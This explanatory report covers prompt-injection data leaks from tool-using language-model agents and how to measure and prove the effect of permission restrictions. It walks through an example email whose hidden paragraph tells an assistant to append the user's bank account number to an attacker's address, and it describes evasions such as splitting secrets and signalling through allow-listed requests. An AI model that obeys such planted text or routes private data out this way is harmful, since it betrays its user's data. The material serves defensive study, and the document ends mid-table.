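# Measuring data leaks from language-model agents whose tool permissions are restricted

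## How a planted instruction becomes a data leak, and what a restriction removes

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions like searching a mailbox or opening a web page, and other software carries them out. Many people now give such agents access to their mail, files and calendars. This exposes users to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the model will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. A common aim is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. Microsoft (2025) lists injection through outside content as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities people report to it. Prompt injection also tops the 2026 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation, according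 to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Developers have responded in part by limiting what agents may do. A permission mode is a setting that fixes which tools, actions, destinations or data an agent may use. A restrictive mode removes something that a theft would need, but it does not stop planted text from reaching the model. How many leaks this prevents, and how to measure that number, depend on how a single leak happens.

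### Agents, tools and connected accounts

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that observes its environment, keeps track of state over several turns, plans towards goals and changes its environment through tools. The model itself only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and the details of the call. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model then writes its next request or its answer.

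A connected account is an outside account (mail, files, calendar, chat) that the user has authorised the agent to use. The authorisation often runs through OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines this standard as a replacement for giving one's password to other companies' software. A password gives an application full access to the account, and the owner can revoke that access for one application only by changing the password for all of them. Under OAuth, the application instead receives an access token, a string that represents a specific set of permissions (the scope) and how long they last. In Hardt's example, a printing service can access a customer's protected photos without learning her username and password. The servers that issue the token and hold the data enforce its scope, so a request outside that scope fails regardless of why the application made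 it.

For a mailbox, the choice of scope decides much of what a thief could do. A tool that brings private data in is a source, and a tool or channel through which data can leave is a sink. Google offers developers these permissions for Gmail, among others:

| Gmail permission | What it allows | Role in a theft |
|---|---|---|
| metadata | View labels and headers, but not message bodies | Limited source |
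| readonly | View messages and settings | Source |
| send | Send email | Sink |
| compose | Manage drafts and send email | Sink |
| modify | Read, compose and send, without immediate permanent deletion | Source and sink |
| full access | All of this, plus immediate permanent deletion | Source and sink |

Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that will do, but the available scopes are coarse. An assistant that only drafts replies may hold a permission that also lets it send them, and no permission in the table limits reading to one message.

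### One email, step by step

The following example is invented, but researchers and developers have described each of its steps. An assistant has two tools. One searches and reads the user's mailbox under the readonly permission, and the other fetches the web page at a given address. The user asks the assistant to summarise an email from some conference organisers.

An attacker wrote that email to look like an ordinary invitation, with dates and a venue. Further down, it contains a paragraph meant for software, perhaps in white text on a white background. The paragraph has instructions, supposedly for confirming the guest's place, to find the bank account number in the guest's recent mail, add it to the end of the web address below, and open that address. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls the innocent-looking text the carrier and the instruction the payload. A carrier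 has to look harmless to a person and relevant enough to the task that the assistant opens it.

The assistant calls the mail tool, which returns the message. The program then joins the user's request, the conversation so far, the earlier tool calls and the new message into one text. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) describes this design as typical of agents. Developers try to mark where the user's words end and outside content begins, using delimiters or role labels. The model still processes all of it as text, and a carefully written message can weaken or bypass those boundaries.

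Whether the model then follows the planted paragraph is a matter of chance. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email that outside researchers reported to the company. The email posed as a follow-up about a restructuring and said the assistant was fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". It worked half the time in testing. That figure comes from one email paired with one user request, a broad request that told the agent to read and check every source that might be relevant.

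Suppose the model follows the paragraph. It calls the mail tool again to search for messages from the user's bank, and the account number enters the working text. It then calls the fetch tool with the attacker's address, followed by a question mark and the number. Web addresses often carry data this way, commonly including the queries sent to search engines. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites also commonly log the addresses visitors request. The theft is therefore complete once the request arrives, whatever page the server sends back, and the attacker can read the number in the log. The user gets a correct summary of the invitation and may never notice the theft.

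The mail server gave messages to an application entitled to read them, and nobody stole a password or broke into a server. McHugh classes this as capability abuse, in which the injection directs how the agent uses permissions it already holds. He cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which uses the phrase "inherently confusable deputy".

The fetch tool is the most obvious way to send data out, but Microsoft describes several others. The assistant's answer may include an image whose address contains the data, and the user's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The answer may also include a link whose address contains the data, which is sent when the user clicks it. A tool that writes to a public code repository can publish the data directly. Even a harmless tool can leak a single bit if the attacker can observe whether the agent called it.

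### The three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), the developer Simon Willison reduced cases of this kind to three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. He argued that an agent that combines all three is easy to trick into stealing its user's data. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak in the example.

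Without access to private data, the assistant can open only the message that the user named. The model may still follow the planted paragraph and fetch the attacker's page, but it has no account number to attach. This prevents a leak only if the working text contains no other secrets, and an earlier conversation or a stored memory about the user may contain some.

Willison points out that an attacker can simply email the assistant. A mail tool could remove such untrusted content by returning only messages from senders on the user's own list, so that the invitation never reaches the model. But the assistant could then no longer read mail from strangers, and receiving such mail is part of what a mailbox is for.

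Without outward communication, the model can still find the account number, but it can only put it in the answer, which only the user sees. Willison wrote in June 2026 that outward communication is the easiest condition to remove without making the assistant much less useful. He was discussing Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound connections.

A theft of this kind requires all three conditions, so if one is certainly absent, the theft can't happen. This follows from logic and needs no experiment, but it is hard to be certain that a condition is absent. For example, removing the fetch tool doesn't remove the third condition if data can still leave through images. The three conditions also apply only to theft. An agent that can send mail might send phishing links to the user's colleagues without leaking any private data.

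### Families of restriction

The bluntest restriction is to remove a tool. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide to the risks of giving agents more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, advises developers not to offer a tool for fetching web pages unless the system requires one. Without web fetch, the attack in the example fails at its last step, but the agent also can't check the conference's website for a user who legitimately asks. A plugin can also include functions the agent doesn't need. In OWASP's scenario, a developer wants an assistant to summarise mail and picks a plugin that can also send it. An email containing planted instructions then makes the agent forward sensitive messages to the attacker. The first remedy OWASP lists is to use a plugin that can only read mail.

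Another of OWASP's remedies, a read-only OAuth scope, works in that scenario because the stolen data leaves by email. It doesn't help in the running example, where the mailbox is already read-only and the data leaves through the web. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* similarly tells administrators that read actions in a trusted app are less useful than write actions for sending data out, but can still supply the sensitive data an attacker wants. To reduce the data available to an attacker, an organisation has to narrow what the agent can read, for example with Microsoft's sensitivity labels, which can control which documents its Copilot assistant uses.

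An allow-list of destinations lets the agent keep its fetch tool but restricts the tool to listed sites. A request to the attacker's server fails because that server is not on the list. OpenAI regards such lists as helpful but incomplete, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and checking only the first address does not catch a redirect to an unlisted site. A listed site may also accept data from anyone, including the attacker, a weakness Willison has noted in the default lists of two products.

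OpenAI approves exact addresses, letting ChatGPT automatically fetch those that an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded. The crawler may have recorded the attacker's page, but almost certainly not the same address with this user's account number added to the end. Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude has a comparable rule, which Willison describes a researcher bypassing through an exception for links on pages already fetched. The planted text led the model from link to link, one letter at a time, to spell out the user's name. This worked because the choice of which permitted address to fetch can itself reveal information. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

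A system can also choose which tools to allow for each task. Summarising one email only requires reading it, so the program could allow that and withhold mailbox search and web fetch until a later request needs them. Microsoft's guidance to developers recommends a similar approach, in which an agent receives privileges only when needed and loses them after each use. However, if the model picks its tools after reading the email, the planted paragraph can influence the choice. Some tasks also need both mailbox search and web fetch, such as comparing an invoice in the mailbox with the prices on a supplier's website. For those tasks, choosing tools per task leaves all three conditions in place.

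User approval requires a person to accept the model's request before it is carried out. Before the fetch, a window shows the full address, and a careful user sees the account number in it and refuses. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot can draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Anthropic tested how careful users are by replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid developers tested refused it, according to figures that Willison relays. Anthropic published the result in support of an automatic alternative to approval, and a result from coding sessions may not apply to email. But the refusal rate is low enough to count against relying on approval alone, particularly since an attacker can have the model encode the account number so that it looks like the usual string of characters at the end of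 a web address.

The most selective approach labels data and checks the labels before anything is sent out. The account number is labelled "private" when the agent reads it from the mailbox. The fetch tool then refuses any request that depends on private data but allows other requests to the same site. *The Framing Gap* (2026) locates the difference between this approach and an allow-list in the case where a secret may go to host A but not to host B. An allow-list that admits both hosts for ordinary traffic would let the secret reach either. The weak point of labelling is the model, which can reword or split up whatever it reads. A cautious system therefore labels everything the model writes after seeing a private item, which blocks some harmless requests.

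*Environment Steering* (2026) contains rules of this type for agents. One allows outbound email, including any text that came from tools, to go only to the recipient the original task authorised, and the agent has to try again if a message breaks the rule. Another allows an invitation to a code repository only if the invited person's address appears in a request email in the linked inbox and was not planted there by an injection. Checking whether an address was planted is much harder than checking whether it appears, because a genuine address and a planted one can arrive in the same inbox with the same label.

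### Limits in code and limits in the prompt

A developer can impose many of these restrictions in code or merely ask for them in words. For example, the developer can remove the fetch tool, or keep it and add a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) forbidding the model to send private data to outside sites. Microsoft calls defences imposed in code deterministic, meaning that the design guarantees a particular attack will fail even though the model remains unpredictable. It classes system prompts as probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every instance. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique is also probabilistic. It transforms outside text, for instance by putting a special character between all the words, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Willison objects to relying on such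 instructions because an attacker can phrase a command in endless ways, and nobody can be confident that the protection will hold every time.

Once an attacker has fooled the model, it writes a request to fetch the attacker's address with the account number attached, whether the limit is in the prompt or in code. The software carries out that request if the limit is in the prompt, but refuses it if the limit is in code. OWASP therefore wants the systems that receive an agent's requests to decide what is allowed and check every request against policy, instead of trusting the model's judgement. OAuth scopes already work this way. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, OpenAI claims the same property for part of Lockdown Mode, which it says "deterministically disables" certain tools. User approval falls in between, because code can make the request wait for a click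 but cannot control what the person decides.

Limits written in a prompt and limits enforced in code require different evidence. A prompt-level limit has a failure rate that only repeated trials can estimate. A limit in code is guaranteed to block the route it covers, but data might still leak through routes that its designers overlooked.

### What the restrictions leave in place

None of these kinds of restriction stops the model from reading the planted paragraph. OpenAI acknowledges that under Lockdown Mode, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's behavior and cause an incorrect answer. With web fetch removed, the assistant in the example may still search the mailbox for bank messages, leave the conference's real dates out of its summary, or tell the user to pay the registration fee into the attacker's account. It may also print the attacker's link with the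 account number in it, and if the user clicks the link, the user's own browser sends the number to the attacker. A count of how often the model obeys the email will therefore differ from a count of how often the account number reaches the attacker's log.

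## How a leak rate is defined and calculated

A leak rate is the share of attacked runs in which private data reaches a place the attacker can see. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it counts as attacked if something the agent reads contains a planted instruction. The measured rate can depend heavily on what researchers choose to stand in for private data and where they look for it.

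### Canaries and matched runs

Instead of using real secrets such as bank details, researchers plant a canary, a made-up secret whose appearance outside the agent proves a leak. In *The Framing Gap*, the canary is the string SECRET_12345 and the agent's task is to summarise a web page. The sending tool is a dummy that records the model's requests without opening a network connection. The task gives the model no reason to use the string, so a leak has occurred if the string appears in the reply or in a call to any host except the trusted one.

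Agents mishandle data even when nobody is attacking them, so a leak in an attacked run does not prove that the attack caused it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks with no attacker, and none completed all the tasks correctly and safely. *The Framing Gap* therefore runs its tests in pairs, one with a clean page and one with a poisoned page, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent keeps the secret in the clean run and leaks it in the poisoned run. In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues instead used a separate control group. Their agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages, but did so in 423 of 480 attacked runs.

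The pairing rule measures what the injection adds, so it leaves out leaks that would have happened anyway. Measuring a user's total exposure also requires the leak rate of the clean runs.

A search for the exact canary string also misses a secret that the model reversed or encoded before sending. For some attacks, *The Framing Gap* used a checker that undid every encoding being tested. Such a checker still misses any encoding its designers did not anticipate.

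### Where to look for the secret

Suppose the assistant in the earlier example obeys the planted paragraph, and an allow-list stops its request to the attacker's server. The reply contains a correct summary and no account number. The log of attempted calls records an attempted theft, which is not a leak by itself. No theft appears in the log of calls that the software carried out or in the log on the attacker's server.

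Checking only an agent's replies can miss most thefts of this kind. In 95% of the successful attacks that Lan and colleagues ran, the data left through a web request while the reply looked harmless. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) uses "leak rate" for the share of final answers that reveal a sensitive conclusion. This definition suits the paper's question, which is whether an agent doing an ordinary task combines several tools' results and discloses something it should not, but the resulting rate is not comparable with a count of outbound requests.

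Counting attempted calls measures how easily an attacker can fool the model, while counting completed calls measures how many get past the restriction. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports both for attacks whose goals ranged from stealing data to changing equipment settings. Under its strictest monitor, a program that checks each call against the user's task, a model with 7 billion parameters attempted the attacker's call in 84% of attacked runs, but the attacker reached the goal in only 8%. For a smaller model, the figures were 64% and 1%.

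A theft can take several calls, so the result also depends on which call the tester examines. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested a rule set that lets an agent read the user's own data freely but checks anything that writes or sends. The share of attacks that got past these rules was 11.4% when judged by the first malicious call and 2.0% when judged by the first call that could do harm. Most of the difference comes from attacks that began with a permitted search of the user's data and that the rules caught at a later step.

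The rule that counts leaks should also differ from the rule that blocks them. One guard in *The Framing Gap* blocks exactly the plain-text calls that the scoring rule counts as leaks, so its leak rate is zero by definition, as the paper acknowledges. Aljumaily and colleagues used a scorer that takes no input from any defence. Two of them also labelled samples of runs by hand, and each agreed with the automatic labels on at least 96% of the runs.

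### The formulas

The main measures are ratios:

- Attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal ÷ all attacked runs
- P(egress) = attacked runs in which at least one request reaches the attacker's server ÷ all attacked runs
- Leak@k = attacked runs in which any of the first k outbound requests contains sensitive data ÷ all attacked runs
- Utility = legitimate tasks completed ÷ legitimate tasks attempted

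The leak rate is the attack success rate when the attacker's goal is to obtain private data. Lan and colleagues introduced the measures P(egress), where "egress" means outward traffic, and Leak@k. P(egress) can be higher than the leak rate because a request can reach the attacker without carrying the secret. In one of their set-ups, 29 of 30 runs contacted the attacker's server, but the first request carried sensitive data in only 26.

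Any leak rate has to be reported with a measure of utility, because an agent that refuses every task leaks nothing. Restricting an agent does not always lower its utility. The smaller model that Aljumaily and colleagues tested completed 50% of its legitimate tasks with no defence and 71% behind the strictest monitor, which blocked unauthorised actions that the model attempted by mistake.

All these ratios are based on the number of runs or tasks, so a run that leaks one account number counts the same as a run that leaks a whole mailbox. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) instead measures leakage in bits, using the mutual information between the data an agent hides in its messages and the data a receiver recovers.

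### When the attacker splits the secret

In half of their attacked runs, Lan and colleagues used planted text to instruct the agent to cut the secret into four pieces and send each in its own request. Leak@1 fell from 0.967 to 0.263, a drop of 73%. The number of secrets that got out may have fallen by less, because a four-character piece of a password can look like routine technical data, and the attacker's server can join the pieces afterwards. If a checker searches each request for a complete account number and the agent sends the number in four parts, Leak@k is zero for every k even though the attacker has the whole number.

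Splitting the secret also made the attack less reliable, since the model had more steps to get right. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 60% to 90% of these runs, depending on the set-up, compared with 97% to 100% when it sent the secret whole. This drop is much smaller than the drop in Leak@1, so Leak@1 probably fell mostly because the checker didn't recognise secrets sent in pieces.

However, the published figures do not fit the formula. Lan and colleagues say that any fragment of the secret counts, and they report a Leak@3 of 0.158 for split secrets. Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because a run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. They also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which every piece of the secret arrives, but report no value for it.

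### Replay and live runs

In a live end-to-end run, the restriction is active while the agent works, so the agent can react to a refusal. In a replay, researchers take logs of runs without the restriction and work out which calls it would have blocked. Replay takes little compute and tests every set of rules on identical runs, whereas live results vary by chance. In *The Framing Gap*, the same GPT-4o configuration leaked in 51 of 160 runs on one occasion and 64 of 160 on another.

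Replay assumes that a blocked attack is over. A live agent might find another route, such as putting the data in an image address after a web fetch fails, so this assumption makes the restriction look safer than it is. Replay also assumes that a legitimate task fails if the restriction blocks one of its calls. This overstates how many legitimate tasks the restriction stops, because a live agent might finish the task with another tool.

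Shavit points out both problems in his own replay of logs from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions. Without a defence, attacks on the GPT-4o agent in these logs succeeded in 45.7% of runs. His full set of rules reduced this to 3.3% in replay. A tool filter, which has a model choose the permitted tools before the agent starts, reduced it to 6.5% in end-to-end runs. The lower figure does not show that his rules are better than the filter, and he does not claim that it does.

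He also attempted a live test with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it, even without a defence. He did not test the restricted versions because there were no successful attacks for a restriction to prevent. A live comparison needs attacks that work at least sometimes when the restriction is off.

### What zero leaks can show

A result of 0 leaks in 20 runs does not mean that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with an observed count. For zero leaks in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval simplifies to:

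Upper limit = z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For 20 runs this is 3.84 ÷ 23.84, or about 16%. For 48 runs it is about 7%. A tester would need 381 runs without a leak to bring the limit below 1%.

The limit accounts only for chance variation in a sample of similar runs, not for untested attacks. Small changes to an attack can greatly change its success rate. In *The Framing Gap*, success rates for five wordings of the same trick ranged from 0% to 100%.

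### Reductions and repeated tries

The tool filter's reduction from 45.7% to 6.5% is a fall of 39.2 percentage points. Divided by the original 45.7%, this is an 86% reduction. But an attacker can send more than one email. If every try succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With the filter, each try succeeds 6.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.935^10, or about 49%. Without the filter, the rate is 45.7% per try, and at least one of ten tries almost always succeeds. On this calculation, the filter reduces the chance of a leak by 86% for one try but by only about 51% for ten.

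A success rate therefore means little unless the number of tries is known. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to make models answer requests they would normally refuse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, they describe a common version of attack success rate that counts a request as successful if any of up to K responses succeeds. By the formula above, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that "attack success rate" has different meanings both between studies and within them.

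Tries are seldom independent in the way the formula requires, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of success and treats tries as independent only for that request. With an average leak rate of 6.5% per try, the chance of at least one leak in ten tries is 49% if every task is equally likely to leak, but still 6.5% if 6.5% of tasks leak every time and the rest never do. If the attacker repeats the same attack, the true figure lies between these two.

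The results from Aljumaily and colleagues are close to the second case. With the larger model, every success against the strictest monitor came from one task out of 13, in which the agent wrote a false pressure report. Calculated task by task, the success rate stays at 8% after ten tries, whereas applying the formula to the overall average gives about 55%.

An attacker who changes the attack between tries can do better than the formula predicts. In *The Framing Gap*, one randomly chosen wording of a trick succeeded 52% of the time on average. Trying three different wordings raised this to 96%, while the formula predicts 89%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) let attackers try up to 64 times per task and revise the attack in response to the agent. Against GPT-5.5, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. The formula predicts 27% for 64 independent tries at that rate, but the revised attacks reached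 65%. Against Sonnet 5, the original attacks succeeded on 2.05% of tasks, for which the formula predicts 73%, but the revised attacks reached only 31%.

### Intervals over tasks

Differences between tasks also affect the margin of error. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 attacks on the larger model behind their strictest monitor, 12 for each of 13 tasks. Twelve attacks succeeded, all on the same task. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval around this 8% success rate would be 4% to 13%. When the researchers resampled whole tasks instead, the interval was 0% to 23%. The wider interval is the relevant one for predicting results on other tasks, because the 11 repeat runs of the vulnerable task provide little information about them.

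*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the runs within a task count as one observation if they all give the same result, and as separate observations if they are unrelated. Confidence intervals that ignore this grouping tend to be too narrow. According to *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), adjusting for grouping is appropriate when the groups are a sample from a larger population. Benchmark tasks usually represent the wider range of things users ask agents to do, although benchmark designers do not draw them at random.

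Shavit calculated his intervals over tasks, which gave 38% to 53% for the undefended rate of 45.7%. Treating the roughly 490 runs as independent would have narrowed this to about 41% to 50%. Some tasks may also have many more runs than others. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 314 to 742 attacked runs per task, averages each model's runs within a task before averaging across models, so a model with more runs does not dominate the task's result.

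Resampling tasks does not work when the sample contains no leaks, because every resample also contains none. Aljumaily and colleagues obtained an interval of 0% to 0% this way for one combination of defences, which is not evidence that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that it assumes independent data. A cautious alternative is to use the number of tasks in the Wilson formula instead of the number of runs. Shavit's 20 live runs covered only ten tasks, so this change raises the upper limit from 16% to 28%.

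## What can be proved about an agent with restricted tools

An agent that leaks nothing in tests may still leak under an attack that wasn't tested. A proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as the real agent and attacker fit its assumptions. Any such proof needs an exact definition of a leak, and the classical definition is too strict for most agents.

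### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secret. For example, if two runs of an agent differ only in the user's account number, and the attacker sends the same email in both, then everything that reaches the attacker must be the same in both.

An agent that satisfies noninterference leaks nothing to that observer, but few useful agents satisfy it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. The assistant violates noninterference because its answers depend on the calendar, even though the user wants it to send them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, similarly argue that once an agent has called a tool that may read private data, enforcing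 noninterference would essentially stop it from using any tool whose effects outsiders can see.

One remedy is a release policy that lists what the agent may disclose. Someone has to write that policy for each task, and it doesn't separate what the task discloses from what a planted instruction adds.

### Relative security

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, a list of steps that a trusted planner derives from the user's request before either agent reads any outside content. Both also run under the same monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows planted instructions, while the attacker chooses which planted instructions the real agent's model follows and when.

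A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees different things. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak between two secrets, the reference agent also has a leak between those two secrets. Planted instructions then let the attacker tell two secrets apart only if the task alone would have done so too.

Suppose an email to the meeting assistant contains the instruction "send your calendar" but no meeting request, and the assistant obeys. The assistant can still be relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine request. If the email also asks the assistant for a password-reset code in its memory, and the assistant sends it, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

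Like the paired runs in *The Framing Gap*, this comparison doesn't count data that the task gives away by itself.

The definition can also be too permissive. For example, suppose an assistant normally tells anyone whether a guessed code is correct, but a planted instruction makes it send the whole code. The assistant still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes some guess would have told them apart. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without knowledge of the secret.

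### The fence theorem

Dongol's main example resembles the conference invitation described earlier. The plan is to read the user's account number, read an email, and write a summary for the user. The agent also has a fetch tool that the plan never uses. As before, the number leaks if the model obeys the planted instruction to fetch the attacker's address. The reference agent fetches nothing, so the summariser is not relatively secure.

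A fence is a monitor rule that revokes chosen tools when the agent reads untrusted content. If a fence covers the fetch tool, the model can still request the attacker's page, but the monitor denies the request, so the attacker sees nothing and the user still gets the summary.

The fence theorem extends this result to every plan. It guarantees relative security under these conditions:

- The monitor revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call, at the first untrusted read.
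- Nothing gives those tools back later.
- Each instruction that the model obeys produces a single call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that go through, but not their timing or any denied requests.

The theorem covers runs that end. For an assistant that runs indefinitely, Dongol adds the condition that the model cannot obey planted text forever without returning to the plan.

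The proof works because a silently denied call changes nothing the attacker can see. While the real agent makes the denied call, the reference agent waits, and then both take the same next step of the plan. Every run of the real agent therefore looks to the attacker like a run of the reference agent. The same argument proves the stricter, uniform version. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result.

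This argument does not depend on how the attack is worded, although wording made a large difference in the tests in *The Framing Gap*. Dongol shows that Spotlighting, which marks outside text, offers no such guarantee. For any marking scheme, there is a possible model that processes marked text exactly as a vulnerable model processes unmarked text. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model behaves that way.

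The single-call condition also matters. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email back to its author. A planted instruction makes no call but overwrites the stored email with the secret, so the plan's own permitted message carries the secret to the attacker, and the fence doesn't stop it. Discarding any changes that planted instructions make to the plan's data prevents this attack.

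### When to lock and what to approve

A plan can also raise the fence itself by calling a lock, which disables sending for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock:

| Order of steps | What the attacker can obtain |
|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, lock | The secret, sent before the lock |
| Read email, lock, read secret | Data already in the agent's memory, sent before the lock |
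| Lock, read email, read secret | Nothing, if each injection is a single call |

A mail assistant must therefore lose its sending tools before it opens the first message from outside. Removing them just before it searches for bank details is too late if an earlier conversation left private information in its memory.

Assistants that handle one request after another eventually need their tools back. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the model's working text, the model can still follow instructions in that email. Dongol proves that returning the tools is safe, under the theorem's other conditions, if a fresh session first clears everything the model retains from outside content. Long-term memory can break this condition because the assistant can save a planted instruction in one session and load it in the next, so the monitor has to treat stored memories as untrusted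 content too.

Requiring the user's approval is an alternative that keeps the sending tool available. Suppose the assistant reads an email containing planted text, and the user approves a reply. If the approval covers the tool rather than the specific reply, it permits the next message whatever it contains. The assistant can then obey the planted text and send private data instead. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

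If the approval covers the exact call, the monitor allows only the reply the user approved. An injected message gets through only if it is identical to that reply, so the attacker receives nothing new. Dongol proves this for every planted instruction that tries to send a message, provided the model sometimes declines to obey. A small leak remains if the attacker can measure timing, because when the private data happens to equal the approved reply, the injected copy goes out one step early and reveals the match.

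The proof treats the approved reply as trusted input, which assumes the user read it. Anthropic's test of permission prompts gives reason to doubt that assumption. Approving exact calls ensures only that the software sends what the user accepted, even if the user should have rejected it.

### Two tools, and one permitted address

In one of Dongol's results, the summariser is secure with only its inbox tool, because it has no way to send the account number out. It is also secure with only its fetch tool, because the attacker's email never reaches the model. With both tools it leaks, and checking each tool separately would miss the leak. Connecting a new account therefore calls for checking the whole set of tools, including those the user connected earlier.

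Removing a tool can also change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan is for the agent to email a report to an outsider, and a planted instruction makes it send the same report through a web fetch. The agent is relatively secure because the fetch gives the outsider nothing new. Without the email tool, the reference agent sends nothing, so the same fetch counts as a leak even though the outsider learns no more than before.

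The second result is that an agent can leak information even when an allow-list restricts its requests. Dongol's monitor permits a fetch only if it requests the exact address of one newsletter, with nothing added. If an email asks the model to send the account number to the attacker's site, the monitor blocks the request. If an email asks for the newsletter, the request goes through but reveals nothing. But a third email can tell the model to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor allows only the newsletter request, so an attacker who can see whether that request went out learns whether the secret is 0.

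This reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but an eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so 27 such answers would be enough to identify it if the language model obeyed every time. Dongol's simplest attacker model doesn't detect this leak because it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages, but the attacker model that includes timing does. Anyone who claims that an allow-list is secure therefore has to state what the attacker can observe.

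### How CaMeL and FIDES track data

Restricting an agent's tools also blocks legitimate uses of them. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, instead track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools, and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A policy checks those tags before every call.

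In the conference invitation example, the plan would be to read the message, have the quarantined model summarize it, and show the user the summary. The planted paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which can return a false summary but can't add a fetch to the plan. If the user had asked to send the summary to a colleague, the policy could also check whether that colleague is allowed to read everything that went into it.

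The planning model in FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses tool calls one at a time, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Every piece of data has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists its permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the restrictions from all the labels apply to the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

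If the planning model read the invitation directly, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block consequential calls. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model about its contents and request the answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because a single yes or no leaves little room for a planted instruction.

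The agent may make a consequential call only if trusted data led to it, and may send information only to people entitled to read it. In the invitation example, both rules would block the fetch, because an untrusted email prompted it and the attacker is not entitled to read the account number.

### Benchmark results and later replies

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks, while FIDES with its rules switched on carried out none. AgentDojo's automatic scorer had counted 160 and 3, but reviewers manually removed cases in which the scorer counted a blocked call, the rules permitted the action, or the planted text changed some wording without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but some planted text may still have affected the results.

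The researchers also labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. This gives a clear test of the rules, but nobody has a list of the fields that attacks would target in a real mailbox. An attack through a field wrongly labelled as trusted could get past the first rule.

The protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed:

| Agent (GPT-4o, no attacks) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
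|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
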